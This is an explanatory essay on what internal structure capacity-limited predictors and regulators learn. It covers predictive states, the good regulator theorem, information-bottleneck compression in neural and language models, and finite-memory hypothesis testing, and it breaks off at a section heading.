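# What structure a neural network is forced to learn when it is too small for the optimal one

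## The ideal structure, and the ways a learner can be too small for it

A regulator holds some part of the world steady, as a thermostat holds the temperature of a room. A predictor assigns probabilities to what comes next. Cyberneticists and information theorists have proved several theorems about the best possible regulators and predictors, and the popular summary is that each contains a model of the system it regulates or predicts. A trained neural network is rarely optimal. It has a fixed number of units, finite memory of the past and limited time to answer, so the structure described in the theorems may not fit.

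Suppose a source with two hidden states, A and B, prints a long string of the letters a and b. In state A it always prints a, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B it either prints a and stays in B, or prints b and returns to A, again with equal probability. The chance that the next letter is b is 0 immediately after a b. It is 1/4 when there has been one a since the last b, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. A perfect predictor therefore has to count the a's since the last b, with no upper limit on the count.

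A learner with two memory states can register only whether the last letter was a b. However long the current run of a's, its best prediction is the average chance of a b after an a, which is 1/3. This limit raises its error only slightly. A common measure of error is the average surprise, where the surprise at a letter is log₂(1/p) and p is the probability the predictor gave to that letter. The perfect predictor, which has infinitely many memory states, averages 0.678 bits per letter, and the two-state learner averages 0.689. A predictor with no memory, which always gives b a chance of 1/4, averages 0.811. Two states therefore provide about 92% of the improvement that memory makes possible here.

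The ideal structure is the set of internal states that an optimal predictor without resource limits would keep. For this source, it is the infinite counter. The learner's restriction to two memory states is a capacity limit, which is a bound on its resources. Most real cases involve both an ideal structure and a capacity limit, and existing theorems are most useful for the ideal structure.

### Predictive states and belief states

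The source is a stock example in computational mechanics, a branch of physics that measures how much memory a process needs. A slightly different version appears in Crutchfield and Shalizi's *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, where it comes from a chaotic map observed through a two-valued instrument. Two pasts share a predictive state (their term is "causal state") when they give the same probabilities for the whole future. The strings baa and abaa share one because both end in a b followed by exactly two a's. The string baaa belongs to another. The a/b source has one predictive state for each possible number of a's since the last b, so it has infinitely many.

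Crutchfield and Shalizi prove that no other way of sorting pasts into internal states predicts better than the predictive states. Any other sorting that predicts equally well only splits the predictive states further, so it carries at least as much information. They measure that information by entropy, the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over the states, where p is the probability of each state. This is the average number of bits needed to record the current state. For the a/b source, the entropy of the predictive states is about 2.71 bits.

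A belief state represents the same knowledge as a probability distribution over the source's hidden states, given the past. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind. Suppose the source has printed one a since the last b, so the belief is 1/2 in A and 1/2 in B, and it then prints a second a. If the source was in A, it was certain to print a and equally likely to stay in A or move to B, so A's 1/2 splits into 1/4 for each state. If it was in B, it had a 1/2 chance of printing a and staying there, which adds another 1/4 to B. These probabilities add up to 3/4, of which B has 2/4, so the new belief in B is (2/4)/(3/4) = 2/3.

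A belief p in state B becomes 1/(2 − p) after an a and 0 after a b. After a b followed by n a's, it is therefore n/(n + 1). The chance that the next symbol is b is half the belief, which gives the earlier series 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8.

For this source, the belief states and the predictive states match one to one, but they don't have to. Crutchfield and Shalizi describe the same source with three hidden states, two of which give the same probabilities for all future outputs. Two beliefs that differ only in how they divide probability between those two states give the same predictions, so they are different belief states within the same predictive state.

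The number of hidden states is a poor guide to how much memory prediction takes. The source spends half its time in each of its two states, which suggests that 1 bit of memory is enough. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives this as an example of an underestimate, since the true figure is 2.71 bits. Prediction takes more memory because an observer who cannot see the current state has to keep track of a probability distribution over the two states, whereas the source needs only its current state to generate the next letter.

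### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known claim that control requires a model comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970). In their set-up, a system takes a state S with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds with an action R, and a fixed function of S and R determines the outcome Z. The proof treats a regulator as a table p(R|S), which lists how often it produces each action in each state. A regulator is optimal if no other table gives a lower entropy of outcomes, H(Z). Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, not how good they are, so a heating system that holds a house at freezing point all year is as successful by this standard as one that holds it at 20 degrees.

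According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action for each state of the system, given by a mapping h from S to R.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose mornings are hot or cold with equal probability, and on hot mornings the cooler brings the house to 20 degrees. On cold mornings the regulator turns on the heating with probability 4/5, which also gives 20 degrees, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves the house at 10. The outcome is 20 degrees nine times in ten, so its entropy H(Z) is 0.47 bits. Shifting probability from "nothing" to "heat" makes the outcomes more lopsided and lowers the entropy, which reaches zero when the regulator always heats on cold mornings. Whenever one state of the system can lead to two different outcomes, some shift of this kind lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never allows that. It may still choose at random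 between two actions with the same outcome, such as turning on a gas heater or an electric one. The requirement that the regulator be the "simplest" is used only to remove this randomness. Conant and Ashby settle on one of the equivalent actions, which leaves a function from states to actions.

This is a weak sense of "model". If closing the vents gives the same temperature in all weather, the mapping sends every kind of weather to "close the vents", and the regulator's behaviour carries no information about the weather. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies its input would also count as a model, because the proof gives the regulator the true state S directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment, but their proof does not come close to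 showing this.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that the original theorem is also narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only those optimal regulators that are not needlessly complex. As a replacement, they prove that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states indefinitely, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which environment states remain possible. This result covers far more cases but establishes less about each one, since the beliefs depend on the observer's choices and, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge, may be trivial.

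### A memory that must serve many tasks

Wentworth's repair puts the model in what the regulator stores, which is where most people would look for it. In this version, the regulator first receives data X, which bear on the state of the system. It stores something about X in a memory M and then loses access to X. A second signal Y then determines which task the regulator faces, and the regulator has to act using only M and Y.

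He lists four conditions. The regulator is optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility. It receives information in instalments, so it has to carry some over in memory. The memory holds as little information as it can while the regulator remains optimal. The tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors over the system (the posterior is the distribution over S given X, or belief state), the optimal actions differ for at least one value of Y. Under these conditions, the memory takes the same value for two sets of data exactly when they give the same posterior.

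The a/b source shows why. Suppose the regulator is offered a ticket that pays 1 if the source is now in state B, at a price between 0 and 1. It should buy whenever its belief in B exceeds the price. That belief is 2/3 after two a's and 3/4 after three, so at a price of 0.70 it should buy after three a's but not after two. A memory that stored both runs as the same state would make the wrong decision after one of them. Some price lies between any two different beliefs, so an optimal memory must distinguish every run length. Two strings that give the same belief call for the same purchases at every price, so the smallest optimal memory does not distinguish them.

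This argument depends mainly on the variety of tasks. If 0.60 were the only price offered, the regulator would need to store only whether the current run had reached two a's, and it could discard most of the posterior.

A reader's comment on Wentworth's post adds a qualification. The values of M correspond one to one to posteriors, but they are only labels and don't contain the probabilities. Recovering the probabilities also requires the rule that turns M and Y into actions, so only the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior.

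### Optimal first, simple second

Both theorems assume optimal performance and use simplicity as a tie-breaker. Conant and Ashby take the regulators with the lowest possible H(Z) and discard those with unnecessary randomness. Wentworth minimises the information in the memory M, subject to expected utility being as high as possible. A limited learner has the reverse problem, which is to maximise expected utility subject to a ceiling on the information in M.

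If the memory limit is high enough, the ideal memory fits within it and the difference hardly matters. Below that point, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose any price may come up in the betting task and M can take only two values. No two-valued memory allows the right purchase after every run at every price, so no regulator within the limit is optimal, and the theorem describes only optimal regulators. We therefore can't conclude from it whether the best two-valued memory is a blurred copy of the posterior.

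Crutchfield and Shalizi's result also puts perfect prediction before size, since predictive states are the smallest among the sets of states that predict perfectly. It still implies that if every perfect predictor carries at least 2.71 bits, a learner held below 2.71 bits must predict worse. Other tools are needed to work out how much worse, and about what.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) requires only that a regulator do better than no regulation, so its theorem can apply to regulators that are not optimal. Ruffini defines Δ as the number of bits by which turning the regulator on shortens the shortest program that prints the world's output. The posterior weight of any pair of world and regulator is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits of information the two programs share. With a saving of 20 bits, a pair that shares only 10 has a ceiling about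 a thousand times lower than a pair that shares 20. But the theorem does not specify what the shared information is about, and program length does not account for running time. A separate family of theorems infers world models from low regret, the shortfall from the best achievable success, and these come closer to the case of a limited learner.

### Five kinds of limit

"Too small" can refer to quite different shortages. The a/b source makes very uneven demands on them.

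| Capacity limit | What it counts | What exact prediction of the a/b source needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory states | Distinct internal conditions | Infinitely many |
| Bits | Average information carried about the past | About 2.71 |
| Width | Numbers held side by side | One, at unlimited precision |
| Parameters | Adjustable numbers in the rule | A handful, enough for the update 1/(2 − p) |
| Computing time | Operations between input and answer | A few per letter |

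The exact solution therefore fits within a limit of 2.8 bits but not within a limit of a million memory states. Bits here are an average, and the infinitely many high counts add little to it because a run of ten or more a's is under way only about 0.6% of the time. A physical three-bit register, by contrast, has eight settings, so it limits the number of states. A limit of 2.8 bits can also rule out the exact solution for a process with only eight predictive states. If the process repeats a fixed pattern of eight steps, it visits those states equally often, so recording the current one takes 3 bits.

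*Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) connects the bit limit to the theory of lossy compression, which studies the tradeoff between description length and error. For many measures of predictive error, a code for the past never needs a higher rate than the entropy of the predictive states, but any lower rate makes predictions less accurate.

The a/b source is unusually simple in that its predictive states can be listed one by one. According to *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022), a typical hidden process has uncountably many predictive states, and the average number of bits diverges. Width can still be small. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) studies a process called mess3, which has three hidden states and uncountably many predictive states. A belief over three states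 has two free numbers, because the three probabilities sum to 1, and an algorithm given only the output of mess3 found two significant coordinates.

The width given in the table assumes a machine that can divide and that stores numbers without rounding. A real network has to build division out of sums and simple nonlinear steps, which takes extra units or parameters, and rounding makes the longest runs indistinguishable. Width also doesn't directly determine how many features a network can represent, because it can give overlapping directions to more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

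Computing time can be the only thing a learner lacks. For example, a short program can contain the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to its end. It would need few parameters and modest memory, but the search would take too long for it to make even its first move.

### Three things that are easy to mistake for one another

A simplified ideal is the ideal structure with some of its states merged or dropped. The constrained optimum is the best solution of any kind that the capacity limit allows. The trained solution is the one a particular learning procedure reaches from a particular starting point on particular data. People who apply the theorems to actual networks tend to confuse the three, usually by treating the simplified ideal as the constrained optimum and then the constrained optimum as the trained solution.

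A two-state machine that reads a's and b's can be wired in only sixteen ways, so for the a/b source we can check them all. None averages less surprise than the 0.689 bits of the learner from the beginning, which merges all runs of one or more a's. That learner is a simplified ideal, and it is also the constrained optimum among two-state machines that update without randomness. Another simplified ideal, which merges the even run lengths into one state and the odd ones into the other, averages 0.799 bits, hardly better than the 0.811 bits of a machine with no memory. So a neat reduction of the ideal structure can still predict poorly, and for other processes the best limited machine is not a reduction of the ideal structure.

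If training ended at the odd-even machine, anyone inspecting the result would find a real piece of the ideal structure, kept for no good reason. The amount of data also affects what is learned. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) describes fitting every machine of a certain class with one to five states to strings from this same source, which none of them could match exactly. The estimate of how much memory the source uses was expected to rise with the length of the string. A network that counts runs only up to three may therefore lack the capacity to count to four, or the training data may have contained too few longer runs, or training may have stopped too soon. To show that the capacity limit is the cause, one would have to vary it while holding the data and the training procedure fixed.

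## Predicting with too few bits: lossy compression of the past

Information theorists understand limits on bits better than any other capacity limit. Claude Shannon asked how accurately a message can be sent through a channel that can't carry all of it. His answer, rate-distortion theory, applies equally to a memory too small to store all of the past.

An encoder replaces each message with a code word, and a decoder reconstructs the message as well as it can. The rate is the average number of bits the code words carry about the messages. The distortion is the average reconstruction error, by some chosen measure. The rate-distortion curve shows the lowest possible rate for each level of distortion, so a code above the curve uses more bits than its distortion requires.

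The result depends heavily on how error is measured. An MP3 encoder drops frequencies that humans can't hear, which does little damage to a song but ruins a recording of bats. Rate-distortion theory doesn't supply the measure, but in 2000 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way to derive one, called the information bottleneck. The user chooses a second variable, and error is measured as the information lost about that variable. A predictor compresses the past, so the natural choice for the second variable is the future.

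### The price of a bit

Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, work out this case. Their objective uses mutual information, written I(U; V), which is the number of bits by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. A memory R that depends on the past has a cost, I(past; R), and a value, I(R; future). The value can't exceed I(past; future), the predictive information of the source. The best memory is the one that maximises

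I(R; future) − λ · I(past; R).

The parameter λ is the minimum number of bits about the future that each bit kept about the past must provide. When λ is high, the best memory is empty. As λ falls, the best memory grows, and solving the problem for many values of λ gives the best achievable prediction for each amount of memory.

The solution assigns pasts to memory states according to how far their predictions diverge. Let D(past, r) be the relative entropy between the correct prediction after a given past and the prediction attached to state r. It measures the extra surprise, in bits, of someone who predicts with r's probabilities when the past's own probabilities are the right ones. The optimal chance of storing a past as state r is then

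P(r | past) = P(r) · 2^(−D(past, r)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the chances add up to 1. Two more equations complete the solution. P(r) is how often state r occurs overall, and the prediction attached to r is the average of the predictions of the pasts stored there, weighted by how often each occurs in that state.

Each equation depends on the results of the others, so the solution has to be self-consistent. In practice, one starts with a guess, assigns the pasts to states, recalculates each state's prediction, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

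Relative entropy follows from the problem itself. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, start from the requirement that the past should add no information about the future once we know the memory state. The average amount of information it still adds is D, which is exactly the predictive information the memory has lost.

### Three pasts and two memory states

Suppose three pasts are equally likely, and the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.9 after the first, 0.8 after the second and 0.1 after the third. Let the future consist of that one symbol. Telling all three pasts apart takes 1.585 bits of memory and gives 0.418 bits of information about the next symbol. With only two memory states, at least two of the pasts must share a state.

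| Memory | Bits kept about the past | Bits of prediction | Prediction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 1.585 | 0.418 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 merged | 0.918 | 0.408 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 merged | 0.918 | 0.153 | 0.265 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 merged | 0.918 | 0.064 | 0.354 |
| All three merged | 0 | 0 | 0.418 |

If the first two pasts share a state, that state predicts a 1 with probability 0.85. This adds 0.016 bits of surprise after the first past and 0.013 after the second. Together these pasts occur two thirds of the time, so the overall loss is just under 0.01 bits. If the second and third pasts share a state, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.45, which is badly wrong for both, and the overall loss is about 0.27 bits. Each merger saves two thirds of a bit of memory.

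λ determines which distinctions are worth keeping. Separating the third past from the other two takes 0.918 bits of memory and improves prediction by 0.408 bits, or 0.44 bits per bit of memory. Separating the first from the second adds only 0.014 bits per bit of memory. At λ = 0.2, the best memory keeps the first distinction and drops the second, and the formula puts the 0.8 past in the same state as the 0.9 past more than 999 times in 1,000. When λ falls to around 0.02, the best memory begins to separate those two pasts, at first unreliably, because it assigns them to states partly at random.

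As λ approaches zero, the assignment of pasts to states becomes deterministic. Any divergence D between a past and a state drives the factor 2^(−D/λ) to zero, so each past goes to the state with the smallest divergence. If the number of states is unlimited, that smallest divergence is zero, and Still and colleagues prove that the method then recovers the exact predictive states.

The result fails at λ = 0. There is then no penalty on memory, so a memory that stores the entire past scores as well as one that stores only the predictive state. For any λ > 0, a perfect predictor that stores surplus bits scores lower by λ times the surplus. Simplicity broke ties in the same way in the theorems about optimal regulators. Here, though, the same objective also covers memories that predict imperfectly, so the ideal structure is the largest in a range of structures. We can call the states of the smaller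 ones lossy predictive states.

### Sources with nothing cheap to drop

The three pasts compress well because two of them lead to almost the same prediction. Still and colleagues also examine a source that repeats 0011 forever and has no such redundancy. Its predictive states are the four positions in the cycle, which take 2 bits to record and provide 2 bits of predictive information.

The two-state memory in their calculation merges the position before 00 with the position before 11, and the position before 01 with the position before 10, so it records whether the next two symbols will match but not what they will be. It holds 1 bit about the past and gives 1 bit about the future. At every point on the curve, reducing the memory reduces the information about the future by the same amount. Still and colleagues describe this as structure turning into randomness, since a completely predictable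 sequence now looks like a series of coin tosses with one constraint.

Other pairings do equally well. Merging the positions before 00 and 01 would preserve the next symbol exactly and lose the one after it, again using 1 bit of memory. The theory ranks the two memories equally, though they are useful for different predictions. A bit limit therefore determines how much this predictor can retain, but not which part.

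The a/b source from the previous section behaves much more like the three pasts. Still and Crutchfield compressed its pasts of five letters to predict the next two. Six states captured all the predictive information at those lengths. Four states, at 1.92 bits, retained 99.5% of it, three retained 98%, and two, at 0.81 bits, retained 91%. The three-state memory reduces an infinite counter to "none", "one" and "several", with a state for each of the two most distinctive situations and a third for all the longer runs of a's.

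One source between these extremes prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has eight predictive states when pasts are three symbols long. Still and colleagues found that the best four-state memory is a third of the size of the eight-state one and keeps half the predictive information.

The effect of a capacity limit therefore depends on how much the states' predictions differ. Most states of the a/b source give nearly the same prediction, but no two states of the 0011 source have a two-symbol future in common, so merging any two of them makes prediction much worse.

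### Why long pasts defeat the calculation

The calculation needs a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. If there are two symbols, and pasts have length M and futures length N, the table has 2^(M+N) entries. In *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, Marzen and Crutchfield put the practical limit at about 100,000 rows and columns, which allows sequences of 16 symbols, though most researchers had used fewer than five.

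Short pasts and futures can miss most of a process's predictive information. In one standard example, the Even Process, 1s come only in runs of even length between 0s. Its predictive information is 0.918 bits, but Still and colleagues, using pasts of three symbols and futures of two, could capture only 0.29 bits of it. With pasts and futures of equal length, capturing 90% requires eight symbols of each.

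Marzen and Crutchfield shrink the table from both sides. They first replace the pasts with their predictive states, so that pasts with identical predictions share one row. They then group futures that lead to the same conclusions about the past. They prove that compressing the predictive states while preserving information about these groups of futures gives the same trade-off as compressing whole pasts to predict whole futures.

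For the Even Process, the table shrinks to two rows and two columns. The predictive state depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, and the group of futures on whether the number of 1s before the next 0 is even or odd. The complete run of 1s must have even length, so each determines the other. Each bit of memory therefore adds exactly one bit of prediction, as with 0011, and the trade-off is a straight line. The calculations from short sequences had given a curve, which wrongly suggested that useful models of intermediate size exist.

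The smaller table also makes it easier to see which states remain distinct. For a source derived from a chaotic map, with four predictive states, Marzen and Crutchfield lowered the penalty on memory step by step and recorded when the states separated. One state separated before another that predicted the next symbol with more certainty, because the objective counts information about the entire future.

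The method needs the ideal structure before it can simplify it, and inferring that structure from data is very likely NP-hard, meaning that no known procedure is fast in all cases. The compression step that follows is also NP-hard. It can get stuck on solutions that are only locally best, so Marzen and Crutchfield ran it from at least 500 random starting points for each setting of the trade-off between memory and prediction. A theorist who already knows the ideal structure can use this method, but a learner too small to hold that structure can't.

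Their proof shows that if error depends only on how the memory's predictions differ from the correct ones, the best memory under a bit limit never separates pasts that share a predictive state. It simplifies the ideal memory by merging predictive states, possibly at random. A learner judged by its decisions may need to group pasts differently. The proof also assumes that the whole past is read before the memory is written. A network that reads one symbol at a time must update its memory from what it has already kept, and the lossy predictive states may not contain enough information for that.

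### The dispute over a compression phase

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that training a deep network amounts to solving an information bottleneck problem. In their account, the past is the network's input X, the future is the correct output Y, and the memory is a layer's activations Z, the numbers its units produce in response to an input.

Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported measurements from small networks. Training appeared to begin with a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the correct output, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the input. They argued that compression explains why networks perform well on new data. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) describes the compression as surprising, since nothing in the training procedure explicitly rewarded efficient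 representations. If the finding were general, networks would approach the constrained optimum for bits even without an imposed limit.

A network with real-valued activations and no internal noise almost always responds differently to different inputs, so its activations identify the input exactly, before and after training. Researchers obtained changing values for this information by sorting activations into bins and treating everything in a bin as identical, so their results depend on the bins. Many early networks used the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and +1. As training increases a network's weights, more activations move close to these two values and fall into the same bins, so the measured information falls.

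According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), activation functions that level off at both ends produce a compression phase, but linear ones and those that level off at only one end don't. On this view, the phase comes from the choice of activation function, not from learning itself.

Other results do not clearly support either side. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression with estimators that adjust to the network's activity. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) finds no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts a public exchange in which the leading critics, Andrew Saxe and colleagues, were accused of not knowing how to estimate mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv himself later studied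 infinitely wide networks with Alexander Alemi, where mutual information is feasible to compute, and they observed no compression phase.

The evidence linking compression to performance on new data is no stronger. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) lists studies that found a correlation, but also cites a result that deep networks with only linear units can generalise without compression. So the small-network experiments don't establish that training compresses in general, or that a network has to compress to work well.

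### Measuring compression in language models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) claim that training brings large language models close to an optimal compression of their data. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn by predicting the next token.

The binning used on small networks would need far too much memory here, so they use a softer method. They rescale every activation vector to the same length, leaving only its direction, and draw 100 random reference directions. They then divide each vector among the references, with larger shares going to the references closer to its direction. Averaging the shares over all the text gives a distribution over the 100 references, and its entropy measures how widely a layer's activations spread. They average this entropy across layers and scale it so that the maximum is 1.

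Mutual information with the input is this total spread minus the average spread among activations that share the same input token. If all the activations for "bank" point the same way, knowing the token removes most of the uncertainty about the activation, so the information is high. The information is zero if they are spread as widely as the activations for all tokens together. Grouping activations by the tokens that follow gives a similar estimate of information about the output.

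They applied the method to OLMo2, a family of open models with published intermediate versions from training, using 10,000 text samples from a broad web crawl. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output rose first. Then, as prediction error levelled off, information about the input fell while information about the output held steady. The same two phases appeared on two other datasets, and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

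Most of the information in the activations concerned the current token and the three before it. Conklin and colleagues also measured how information in the activations of 47 models correlated with their average scores on six benchmarks. Output information alone had almost no correlation (0.08), but the ratio of output to input information correlated at 0.52. The ratio didn't predict how well models followed precise formatting instructions (0.07). Information about which of two answers human raters preferred correlated more strongly with the average score (0.76), so what a model retains appears to matter at least as much as how efficiently it does so.

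### How much "optimal" means here

The claim of optimality depends on that ratio. Conklin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the bound because activations computed from the input can't hold more information about the output than about the input. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the true frontier, the most output information any code can hold for a given amount of input information, is generally lower.

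The three pasts show how large the gap can be. The sensible two-state memory provides 0.408 bits of prediction from 0.918 bits of memory, a ratio of 0.44, yet no other way of merging the pasts into two states does nearly as well. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence of poor compression. A high ratio would be more informative, because no code can pass the true frontier, and a model close to the looser bound would also have to be close to the frontier if the estimates were sound. Conklin and colleagues could compute the frontier numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. For larger vocabularies, they assumed it follows the straight line.

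A more basic problem is that Conklin and colleagues cut the context short. A model's activations can depend on as many as 512 tokens in these tests, but almost every longer context occurs only once in the data, so its contribution can't be estimated. They therefore describe the input by its last one to four tokens, and rely mainly on one to three. Shortening the input undermines the bound itself. If an activation stores a word from ten tokens back that helps to predict the next one, it holds information about the output but none about the current token, and the ratio can exceed 1. Some of the four-token estimates do exceed 1. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, but the shortened context could produce it without any sampling error.

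Longer contexts bring the models closer to the line, but this may not mean that they compress better. In running text, the three tokens before a given point are the same kind of data as the three after it, and the authors suggest that this is why input and output information converge at that length. If so, a ratio near 1 could partly reflect this similarity rather than the removal of useless detail.

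Averaging over layers hides differences between them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well each layer represents meaning rather than wording. Performance is weak around the most compressed layers, roughly 40% to 60% of the way through the network, and wording has the most influence near there. The information that matters for meaning therefore seems easier to find in other layers.

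The evidence still supports only a relative finding. With the text and estimator held constant, the larger OLMo2 models move towards the line late in training, and across many models the ratio is somewhat related to performance. These results are far from showing that the models hold the best possible summary of the past for their size.

### Smaller networks do not simply compress more

The OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters gained output information as the larger models did but then failed to compress, although one might expect a smaller network to discard more. It oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line, while the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters approached it. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress, and suggest that a given level of complexity in the data may require a minimum number of parameters.

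A network's parameter count limits how complicated a rule it can use to turn text into activations, but doesn't directly limit how many bits those activations carry. Working out which details of a text can be discarded may take a complicated rule, and a network with too few parameters to represent that rule would keep details that a better summary would omit. Consistent with this, the OLMo2 1B model carried proportionally more information about the current token and less about its context than the larger models.

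However, the OLMo2 comparison includes no model between 1 and 7 billion parameters, so 7 billion is not a measured threshold. In Pythia, an older family of models, the pattern was reversed. The model with 1.4 billion parameters went through both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining input information late in training. Pythia is closer to a controlled test of size, because all its models trained on the same data in the same batches for the same number of steps.

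Conklin and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough, and that the smaller one had an easier task than its OLMo2 counterpart. Pythia's training text contains about 300 billion tokens, against 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. A third model family supports the second part of this explanation. SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on 11 trillion tokens, also failed to approach the line. Whether a network compresses therefore seems to depend on its size relative to the amount of data and the length of training, but these experiments can't yet separate the effects of the three.

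## When the best limited machine is not a simplified ideal one

Merging predictive states is the best option under a bit limit, but the best limited machine is not always the ideal one with some detail removed. One exception is the problem solved in *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970), in which the machine has to update its memory after every observation.

Suppose a machine receives the results of an unlimited series of tosses of one coin. The coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. After each toss the machine guesses which case holds, and its error is the long-run share of wrong guesses, averaged over both cases.

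A head is 1.5 times as likely from the 60% coin as from the 40% coin, and the reverse holds for a tail. The odds in favour of the 60% coin are therefore 1.5^d, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. An ideal observer keeps track of d, which can be any whole number. It never needs to act at random, and its error falls to zero as the tosses accumulate.

### Two and three memory states

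A machine with two memory states can do no better than remember the last toss and name the coin that favours that result. This strategy is wrong 40% of the time.

With three states, the obvious design is a counter that moves up one state on a head and down one on a tail, and stays put when it can't go any further. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the shares of time it spends in each state with the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In the long run, the counter moves from state 1 to state 2 as often as it moves back, so 0.6·m₁ = 0.4·m₂, and m₂ is 1.5 times m₁. Likewise, m₃ is 1.5 times m₂. The shares add up to 1, so they are 21.1%, 31.6% and 47.4%.

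The counter outputs the 40% coin in state 1 and the 60% coin in state 3. State 2 is equally likely with either coin, so any answer given there is wrong half the time. The error is 36.8%, which is the 21.1% chance of being in the wrong end state plus half the 31.6% chance of being in state 2. None of the 729 ways to wire three states without randomness has a lower error.

The counter is weak because it spends almost a third of its time in the uninformative middle state. Hellman and Cover fix this by making it leave the end states only rarely. In state 1, a head moves the machine up with only a small probability δ, and in state 3, a tail moves it down with the same probability. The balance equations become 0.6δ·m₁ = 0.4·m₂ and 0.6·m₂ = 0.4δ·m₃. The δ cancels in the ratio of m₃ to m₁, so m₃ is still 2.25 times m₁, but m₂ shrinks to 1.5δ times m₁. With δ = 0.01 the error is 30.9%, and as δ shrinks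 it approaches 1/(1 + 2.25), or 30.8%.

The error never reaches that figure. At δ = 0 the machine would stay forever at the first end it reached. If it started in the middle, the first toss would determine its answer, and the error would go back up to 40%. There is therefore no best three-state machine, because each one can be improved slightly. These machines are also slow. With δ = 0.01, a machine at the wrong end needs about 280 tosses on average to reach the right one.

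### Why the counter is not a merged version of the ideal

The sequences HHHTT and TTHHH both contain one more head than tails, so the ideal observer treats them identically. The plain three-state counter distinguishes them. If it starts in the middle state, it ends in state 1 after HHHTT and in state 3 after TTHHH, and gives opposite answers.

A true simplification of the ideal would record only whether d is negative, zero or positive. Those three states would be enough to bring the error to zero, but no three-state machine can keep the record up to date. When d is positive and the next toss is a tail, d drops to zero if it was 1 and stays positive if it was higher, and the record doesn't distinguish between these cases.

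### The general bound

Hellman and Cover's bound depends on a number γ, which is the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can have between the two hypotheses, divided by the smallest. For the two coins, γ = 1.5/(1/1.5) = 2.25. With S memory states and equally likely hypotheses, the lowest error that a machine with fixed rules can approach is

1 / (1 + γ^((S − 1)/2)).

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) sketch the proof in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*. For each state, they divide the share of time the machine spends there with the 60% coin by the share with the 40% coin. They then line the states up in order of this ratio and cut the line between two neighbours. With either coin, the machine crosses the cut equally often in both directions. Switching coins makes any particular toss at most 1.5 times more or less likely, so the ratios on either side of the cut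 can differ by a factor of at most γ = 2.25. A line of S states has S − 1 cuts, so the ratios at its two ends differ by a factor of at most γ^(S − 1). If the machine does equally well with both coins, its odds of being right can't exceed the square root of γ^(S − 1).

Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, gives the matching formula for plain counters with an even number of states.

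| Memory states | Lowest error with randomness | Error of the plain counter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 11.6% | 22.9% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 16.5% |

When the hypotheses have unequal prior probabilities π₀ and π₁, the bound becomes [2√(π₀π₁γ^(S − 1)) − 1]/(γ^(S − 1) − 1) if γ^(S − 1) is at least the ratio of the larger prior to the smaller. Otherwise, the machine should ignore the tosses. Suppose the 60% coin has a prior probability of 90%. With three states, γ^(S − 1) is about 5, well below the ratio of 9, so the machine can't improve on always naming the 60% coin, which is wrong 10% of the time. A fourth state makes the tosses useful, but lowers the error only to 9.9%.

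The bound also holds when the coin's bias can change between flips. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) considers an adversary who can see the machine's past states and chooses the probabilities for each observation from a set fixed by the true hypothesis. In general, the paper's upper and lower bounds on the error are within one memory state of each other. If the adversary can choose any chance of heads that is at least 60% under one hypothesis and at most 40% under the other, the bounds coincide and the error is the same as for the original coins.

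### Ignoring good evidence

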